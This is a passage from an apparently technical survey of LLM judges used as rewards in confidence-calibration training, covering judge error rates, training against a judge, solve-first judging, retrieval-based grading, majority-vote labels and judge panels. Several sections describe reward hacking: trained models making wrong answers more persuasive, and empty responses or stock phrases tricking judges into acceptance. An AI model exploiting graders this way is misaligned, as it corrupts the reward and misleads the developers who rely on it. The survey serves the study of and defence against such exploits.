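For this judge, α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, and a model trained on its verdicts would maximize its reward by stating a confidence of 0.83 in an answer certain to be wrong. The figures compare different models, so they do not prove that α rises as one model improves during training.

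Judges also reject more correct answers on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the same study rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. At those rates, a model that is certain of a correct answer would learn to state a confidence of about 0.99 on the easiest problems and 0.51 on the hardest. Judges often work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

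A more capable judge doesn't necessarily help. On hard mathematics problems, judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5.

### When the judge resembles the model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a judge's gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If A is the accuracy of all answers and s the share accepted, the gain equals

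J × A(1 − A) / s

A judge with no gain therefore has a J of zero, unless the answers are all correct or all wrong.

Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of other models in the same family (such as Llama or Qwen), and most from judging those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers than weaker models did, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the solutions and found that models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

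Training in reasoning made Qwen models better at solving problems but worse at catching their own mistakes. One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they answer, so a second check may find little that the first one missed. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their responses, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

Verification helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling it in, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. A model that has learned a false claim will tend to give it as an answer and then mark it correct when judging. If the model's own verdicts determine the confidence reward, it will also learn to state high confidence in that claim.

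### Training against a judge that sees the answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question, judged them without a reference answer, and trained to prefer the ones it accepted to the ones it rejected. A separate check, which neither the judge nor the training used, compared the final answers with the dataset's own. Exact match was reliable for this because the answers were whole numbers.

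Over the two rounds of the experiment, the share of the four-billion-parameter model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy on the hidden check went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs on 1,319 test questions.

Chenyu Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. If A is the model's accuracy, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

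(1 − A)α − Aβ

It cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. The table shows how the gap varied with accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| GSM8K, 8B model, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
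| Related mathematics problems, 4B model, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

The gaps were small when the model was usually right, but a small gap does not make the judge safe for confidence training. In the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. If its errors are random at that rate, the model scores best by stating a confidence of 0.54 in an answer that is certain to be wrong, however rare such answers are.

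Low accuracy can also arise without deliberate restriction. On recent programming problems, a small Qwen3 model with reasoning enabled passed the tests 30.1% of the time. When it judged its own programs, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones, even before any training against the judge.

Two controls suggest that rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the rise in acceptance. When Chenyu Zhou rewarded exact matches instead and changed nothing else, the gap stayed almost the same and accuracy rose by about 3 points. In the second control, the original judge graded answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but the model had learned to make them look more plausible.

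With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, acceptance rose clearly in only three of five runs. The effect was also weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers.

Judges from other model families did not solve the problem. Chenyu Zhou regraded the four-billion-parameter model's answers with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. In the first run, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after it. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% after training. Across three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

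Using this panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change. Judges from different families may therefore catch more errors in a fixed set of answers but become unreliable once a model trains on their verdicts.

### Solving before comparing

Telling a judge to solve the problem is not enough if it can go along with the answer it sees. Chenyu Zhou told the judge to work out the solution before scoring and to reject when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the model's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2%, even though the model's answer was visible throughout.

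Hiding the model's answer while the judge solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, this procedure accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. The next table shows the confidences with the highest expected reward under these error rates.

| Judge | α | J | Confidence when p = 0.9 | When p = 0.5 | When p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the answer, before training | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
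| Sees the answer, after training | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Solves first, after training | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

With the judge that sees the answer, a confidence above 0.9 earns the most reward for nearly every answer, right or wrong. When the judge solves the problem first, the confidence that earns the most reward stays close to the true probability that the answer is correct.

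The procedure also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the 95% upper limit on α is about 1%. The model's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the verdicts improved rather than the model's mathematics.

The false positive rate is low because a judge whose answer does not depend on the model's accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate on the questions the model got wrong. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. The judge that was only told to solve the problem accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so the answer it saw must have influenced it.

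The bound is not much use on questions that the judge cannot solve. Suppose the judge finds the right answer to a question with probability c and makes the model's particular mistake with probability m. It accepts a correct answer with probability c and the mistake with probability m, so the signal that separates them is

J = c − m

If c is 0.30 and m is 0.05, J is still positive, but the judge rejects 70% of correct answers. A model that is certain of its correct answer would get the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.30. If c stays at 0.30 but m is 0.40, J is negative. The best expected reward is then 0.16 for a mistake and 0.09 for a correct answer, so the model learns to prefer the mistake.

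This limit appears in programming problems. Chenyu Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem and measured how far their acceptance of the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed the tests. When judges solved each problem themselves first, this gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

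The judge in the GSM8K experiment also had an unusual advantage. It solved 93% of the problems, while the same model with its reasoning switched off solved only about 20%. A developer who trains a model near the limit of its ability may not have a judge that is so much better. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved each problem first could write 2,048 tokens, while the judge that saw the answer could write only 256, so more room to reason may explain part of the improvement.

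A judge that solves the question first also needs a reliable way to compare its answer with the response's. Comparing whole numbers is easy, but exact match would reject a correct answer that the judge had worded differently. If the judge solves each question once and reuses its answer, that answer acts as a reference, and one mistake affects the grading of every response to that question. Solving the question again for each response avoids this only when the judge's mistake varies between attempts.

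### Checking against retrieved evidence

A judge often lacks the information needed to check a factual answer, but retrieved evidence can supply it. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built for short factual answers, searches for evidence using only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot steer the search towards passages that support it. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters from the best passages. In a second call, the model either turns this text into a short note with sources or reports that the text does not settle the question.

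The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program calculates the score:

- If the answer commits to nothing, it scores 0. If it offers several candidates, it scores 0.25.
- If it matches a stored reference, it scores 1 without any use of the note.
- If it does not match, the note decides, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction.
- If the answer differs from the references and the note does not settle the matter, the judge relies on its own knowledge. It gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect.
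- If the answer makes a false statement about the very thing the question asks, its score drops to a quarter.

Answers that are less specific than the reference, or only partly complete, get intermediate scores if the note doesn't cover them. The final score is 90% of this result plus 10% of the judge's overall estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

FactForm is therefore a hybrid that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and looks for other evidence only when there is no match. In Feng and colleagues' earlier data, judges that compared answers with references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, so most of the room for improvement was in reducing wrong rejections.

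Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on new answers, using the human labels from the audit described earlier. The balanced error is the average of the mean score of wrong answers and the mean amount by which the scores of correct answers fall short of 1.

| Grader | Mean score of wrong answers | Mean shortfall of correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
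| Best reference-based judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. If we use the two means for α and β, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct has a best confidence of 0.83 with FactForm and 0.72 with the best reference-based judge. For an answer with a 10% chance, the figures are 0.16 and 0.10, so the reference-based judge is slightly better in this case.

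FactForm's advantage came from answers missing from the original references. On answers that EVOUNA, the source dataset, marks as correct, the best reference-based judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 compared with 0.244). FactForm kept much of its advantage without the retrieved note, with a balanced error of 0.087. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm no longer had the lower balanced error.

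Feng and colleagues tested FactForm only as a grader, not as a training reward. A developer who wanted to train with it would need to account for its partial scores. Under the original RLCR reward, v − (q − v)², where v is the answer's score and q is the stated confidence, an answer that always scores 0.5 earns 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. An answer with an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 earns only 0.25 on average at the same confidence. Training would therefore favor answers that reliably get middling scores. The simplified reward, 2qv − q², averages 0.25 in both cases.

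In the test, FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs of the judge, compared with $0.0008 for a reference-based judge. At those prices, the 640,000 verdicts in the first section's example would cost about $2,200 with FactForm and $500 with the reference-based judge. FactForm would cost less than that in practice, because one note can serve all 32 answers to a question.

Retrieved evidence can also be wrong or missing. A loosely worded note can support a wrong answer, and Wikipedia may describe a different date from the one the question refers to. If the grader treats missing evidence as a sign that the answer is wrong, it will mark some correct answers as incorrect.

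In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) measured how often correct facts lack written support. They worked with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between two things, such as a person and a birthplace. They deleted some known links at random, had models fill the gaps, and searched a collection of texts for support. Between 76% and 96% of the correctly restored links had no supporting passage, even after an exhaustive search. Of the links their system rejected for lack of support, 24% to 50% were correct.

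These figures describe database-style facts, many of which never appear in a single passage, so results may be better for ordinary questions. A grader that required textual support would teach a model to state lower confidence in obscure facts even when it knew them well. FactForm partly avoids this by falling back on the judge's own knowledge, but that fallback has a weakness if the judge is the same model as the one being trained. Kang and colleagues found that a Qwen model was more lenient than an independent judge when it checked links it had proposed itself.

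### The model's own majority answer as the label

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without stored answers by using the model's own most common answer as the reference. If 20 of 32 responses to a question give the answer 12, the grader accepts those 20 and rejects the rest. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report that this improved accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

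Under a confidence reward, the same labels would teach the model to base its confidence on how consistently it gives an answer. The grader accepts an answer when it wins the vote, so the acceptance probability s is its chance of winning. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. With 31 votes, that answer wins about 87% of the time, so the best confidence is about 0.87 whether or not the answer is right. With more votes, the best confidence approaches 1, even further above the 60% rate at which the model gives the answer.

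More samples cannot correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in these labels. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. With two possible answers, the chance of the second problem is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

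where m is the number of samples and ρ is the chance that one response is correct. The limit shrinks quickly as m grows. But if ρ is 0.4, the majority is correct 32% of the time with 5 samples and only 13% with 31. A larger sample makes the label more reliably wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that the model's responses alone cannot generally reveal the problem.

The grader's verdicts can be mostly right even when most labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit", in which the grader still rejects most wrong answers because they differ from the wrong label.

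This reward accuracy is misleading for confidence training. Suppose 6 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right answer and 24 give other wrong answers, all different. The majority label produces the right verdict for 24 of the 32 responses, or 75%. But it accepts 6 of the 30 wrong responses and rejects both correct ones, so α is 0.2, β is 1 and J is −0.2. The reward therefore encourages high confidence only in the most common wrong answer.

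Training can then reinforce the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the model give that answer more often, which increases its majority in the next vote. Wrong majorities are also more common on difficult questions. A model trained to state its confidence would become more certain as it gave fewer correct answers.

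The usual update can give each response that matches the most common answer more weight when fewer responses agree on it. If a share f of the responses match, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives each of them an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) in accuracy-only training. That is 2 when 20% match and 0.5 when 80% match. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards the most common answer only when the votes are sharply concentrated on it. This limits the damage from fragmented votes, but it still rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently.

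Several long runs have ended in collapse. Gupta and Joshi report one in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such training can improve a model before it collapses, so an early gain in accuracy is not strong evidence that the method is stable.

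Average accuracy can also hide some of the damage. Across three models in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, average accuracy stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%.

A little outside verification helped considerably. Gupta and Joshi describe three approaches, all tested in accuracy-only training:

- One study used a majority label only after Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had confirmed it. For one model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when training used the correct answers.
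- Another bought correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
- A third gave more weight to votes that a checking tool supported. This beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25 to 39% of the answers that the tool approved were correct. Discarding the votes that the tool did not support made results worse.

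A separate judge trained on majority labels does not provide this kind of outside check. *TRUER* points out that the judge's training examples contain the same wrong majority answers, so the judge can learn the model's mistakes.

### Choosing between the procedures

Each procedure removes the false negatives that come from incomplete references, at least in part, but introduces systematic errors of its own.

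| Procedure | Systematic errors it removes | Systematic errors it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the shown answer | Errors from wrong or incomplete references | Acceptance of plausible mistakes, especially from strong or similar models; rejection of correct answers to hard questions |
| Solving first | Errors from references and most acceptance of merely plausible answers | Rejection of correct answers where the judge fails; acceptance of mistakes it shares with the model |
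| Retrieved evidence | Rejection of correct answers that the references omit but the sources contain | Errors copied from the sources; rejection of facts they omit, if the grader requires support |
| Majority answer | Errors from wrong or incomplete references | Acceptance of the model's most common mistakes and rejection of the correct answers to those questions |

Having the judge solve each question before grading has the strongest evidence for short answers that a program can compare, provided the judge solves most of the questions the model gets wrong. An audit should measure the judge's accuracy on those questions, because a judge with high average accuracy may still fail on them. For factual questions, retrieved evidence can correct an error that the judge and the model have both learned, which solving first and majority labels cannot do.

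## Combining several judges

A panel is a group of judge models that grade the same answer, with a rule such as majority vote that combines their verdicts. Voting works well when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong, and so is the majority, 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time.

Voting cannot fix a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of answers, including one tenth of all answers that every judge misgrades, and their other errors are independent. A majority vote of three judges is then wrong on 13.1% of answers. With nine judges it is wrong on 10.1%, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 10%.

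Most evidence on panels of judges comes from evaluation, usually on tasks other than grading short factual answers. No study cited here used a panel in a confidence reward, so the effects on stated confidence described below are calculated.

### Repeated runs of one judge

Voting over several runs of one judge averages out only the variation between runs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding runs and suggests starting with three to five.

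In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated runs, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses from which a judge picks the better one, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. The judge's votes were so alike that adding more hardly changed its accuracy. On LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent votes typically missed the measured accuracy of the Qwen3 and MiniMax judges by 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for a formula that included the correlation between votes.

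### The effective number of votes

To find out what a panel of different models is worth, a developer can have every candidate judge grade the same human-labelled answers and then compare their errors. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of answers, the correlation of their errors is

φ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two independent judges that are each wrong on 20% of answers would both be wrong on 4%, which makes φ zero. If they are both wrong on 10%, φ is 0.375. With φ averaged over all pairs of judges, a panel of k judges has an effective number of votes of

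k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. For nine judges with an average φ of 0.391, it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges with the same φ already give 1.95. Adding more judges with that φ brings the number closer to 1/φ, about 2.6, but never above it.

The last step is to compare the panel's accuracy with that of its best member. The labels used to pick the best judge should be separate from those used for the comparison, because chance probably raised the top judge's score a little.

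For confidence training, the comparison should cover wrong and correct answers separately. A majority vote among independent judges lowers the error rate if each judge errs less than half the time, but raises it if each errs more often than that. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, the judge that saw the model's answer accepted 65% of wrong answers before training. A majority of three independent judges with that rate would accept 72%.

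The sample size is the number of answers, however many judges grade each one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs, each graded by ten judges. When they treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as separate observations, 79% of samples gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

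### Panels against their best judge

The panel with 2.18 effective votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from each of MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and Kohli treated the most common of 100 human labels per item as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses and the labels come with the dataset.

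| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best judge (%) | Predicted for independent judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

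Items that are hard for every judge explain little of the gap between the panel and the prediction. Kohli found that item difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. Many of the items are ambiguous to people too, but on the 179 where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ from 0.391 to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

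Changing how the votes were combined helped very little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to the predicted accuracy. A method that used the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

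### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

Using judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average φ was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar of all, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a φ of 0.60. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of mixed families performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

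Hossain and colleagues built ten judges by prompting each of five small open models in two styles. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2, the average correlation between judges' errors (φ) was 0.21, and the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Errors were no more correlated between judges with the same prompt style than between others, and slightly less correlated between judges from the same model family. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, same-family judges shared more errors, but the equivalent number of independent votes was about the same, 3.36.

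More accurate judges can be less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but φ was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and small open models was worth 3.83, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The effective number of votes measures how much the votes duplicate one another, so it can't rank panels by accuracy.

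Adding more judges does not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three language datasets with 32 judges and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. But they improved small panels by replacing some strong judges, which add little when another member already makes the same mistakes. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of diversity by 25 to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

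The effective number can also be high when a panel is performing badly. Hossain and colleagues simulated a fault concentrated in judges with position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. As the fault spread, majority decisions became less reliable, but the effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, probably because disagreement between the faulty judges and the rest was mistaken for independence.

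### Where panels have helped

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea. Its judges compared short factual answers with a reference, which is close to the grading task in confidence training, though the paper used them only for evaluation. The panel combined three small models of the time: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table gives agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa.

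| Dataset | Panel | Best member | Average member | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.840 | 0.830 |

Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, and the panel clearly won by that standard. It narrowly beat its best member on two datasets and narrowly lost to it on the third. The panel is still useful to a developer who has no human labels and so can't tell which member is best. Its advantage over GPT-4 was partly due to the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions to 0.725.

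The panel also evened out the judges' individual preferences. On one set of questions, models got their most generous scores when they graded themselves. On another, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to several models with the accuracy people assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen model using scores from a panel of judges as the reward. The judges graded its medical answers against a written list of criteria, and the model did not state its confidence. After training with DeepSeek V3.1 as the only judge, the model scored 0.338 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, it scored 0.296. Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, so averaging lost most of the advantage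 of using the stronger judge alone.

Leaving out disputed answers worked better. When the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, Liu and colleagues replaced the answer's reward with its group's average reward, so the answer had no effect on the update. This removed about 5% of answers and raised the result to 0.347. Another pair of judges, with extra weight for scores given with high certainty, reached 0.364. That pair included GPT-4o-mini, which also did the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from using the same model in both roles. On science questions with known answers, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

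### Modelling the judges' shared biases

Majority voting treats every vote as independent evidence. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that scores reflect both the answer's quality and hidden features, such as length, that influence several judges at once. The method finds patterns of variation shared across the panel, then treats the strongest as quality and the others as bias. If the judges' shared variation depends more on length than on quality, the method picks the wrong pattern, and a small set of human ratings is needed to identify the right one.

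CARE reduced scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. In that best case, simple averaging achieved much of the same gain, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than that of averaging. On six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, one of CARE's two versions came first on five. The other version did worse than majority voting on three, so a developer would need labels to choose between them.

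In one test of an error that a model could exploit, Zhao and colleagues gave panels of small judges the correct reference together with empty responses such as "Thought process:" or a single semicolon. Majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these, depending on the kind of response. CARE rejected all responses of two of the six kinds but still accepted 37% to 50% of the other four. The test included no correct answers, so it does not show whether CARE also rejects more correct answers than majority vote does.

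With human labels, a developer can learn how much to trust each judge. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weights judges by their record on labelled examples and then fits a curve that turns the combined vote into a probability. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method reverses its votes. Across four benchmarks, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping the five most accurate. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with five. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to giving the right option a probability of about 99.4%, so there was little uncertainty left to calibrate. Li used half of each dataset as labelled examples, and his theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known.

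Using a calibrated probability of this kind as the label in a confidence reward would distort the learned confidence. In the earlier audit example, 95% of accepted answers and 30% of rejected ones were correct. If the reward used 0.95 and 0.30 in place of the verdicts 1 and 0, the confidence with the highest expected reward would be 0.82 for an answer with a true probability p of 0.9, and 0.44 for one with a p of 0.1. With the plain verdicts, the second figure would be 0.22. The calibrated labels are averages over all accepted or all rejected answers, so they pull every confidence towards the model's overall accuracy. The corrected verdict (v − α)/J does not have this problem when errors are random.

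### Voting rules in a confidence reward

The voting rule determines the panel's α and β, and so the confidence that the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) runs a verifier three times on each solution and reports whether all, most, or at least one of the runs accept it. With n independent runs, requiring all of them to accept lowers the false positive rate from α to αⁿ, while requiring only one lowers the false negative rate from β to βⁿ. The next table assumes three independent judges, each with α = β = 0.2.

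| Rule | α | β | Confidence when p = 0.9 | When p = 0.5 | When p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Most accept | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| All accept | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| At least one accepts | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Average of the verdicts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Leave out split votes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

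Requiring every judge to accept an answer removes nearly all false positives but rejects half of the correct answers. A model trained on these verdicts would state a confidence of only 0.46 in an answer that is correct 90% of the time.

Averaging the judges' verdicts produces fractional labels such as 2/3. These make the reward less noisy, but the model learns the same confidence as with one judge, because the average verdict has the same expected value as a single one. Like FactForm's partial scores, fractional labels require the simplified reward, 2qv − q², because the original form would favour answers on which the judges disagree.

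Leaving out split votes gives confidences closest to the truth but discards 48% of the graded answers. This result depends on the judges erring equally in both directions. With three independent copies of the lenient judge from earlier sections (α = 0.336, β = 0.162), an answer with an even chance of being right would get a confidence of 0.68. Such judges split more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, so too many of the remaining verdicts are acceptances.

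Systematic errors change the comparison. Suppose the model learns a phrase that makes some judges accept any answer, while each of the others still independently accepts 20% of wrong answers. The table shows the best confidence for a wrong answer that contains the phrase.

| Judges fooled | Most accept | Average | All accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
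| Two | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A panel reduces systematic errors peculiar to one judge, but not those that all the judges share. Requiring every judge to accept an answer protects best against a trick that works on only some judges, but it also rejects many correct answers.

Tricks found in practice often fool several models. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic reasoning openers raise the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Even if the three models erred independently, a majority would accept about 60% of such responses, because the two weaker judges are enough to form a majority. Requiring all three to accept would reduce this to about 8%. Training can also raise these rates, as it did for the unanimous three-family panel in the earlier mathematics experiment.

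### Disagreement and human review

Disagreement among judges is a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. On Kohli's MNLI items, the majority was wrong 37% of the time when the nine judges disagreed and 9% of the time when they all gave the same label. Having people review every disputed item would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items. Disputed verdicts can also lean in one direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that divided the checkers were incorrect, which suggests that the checkers accepted answers too readily.

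*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends panels of three or four models from different families and treats a low share of agreeing votes as a reason to abstain. It also warns that when all the models share a misconception, they agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

Judges agree so often that unanimity alone is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 grading criteria. Claude matched the majority on 97.1%, but its own vote counted toward the majority. The paper cautions that a majority vote is not ground truth.

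Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous labels. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. More votes from similar models are unlikely to expose these errors. Finding them requires human labels on some of the unanimous answers, or a check that does not depend on a language model's judgment.

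## Training only on questions that can be checked

A developer can avoid judge models by training only on questions whose answers a program can check. This removes the mistakes that judge models share, because persuasive writing has no effect on a rule that compares two numbers. However, the rules and stored answers have their own errors, and the model gets no feedback on its confidence for the kinds of question the developer leaves out.

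### What makes a question checkable

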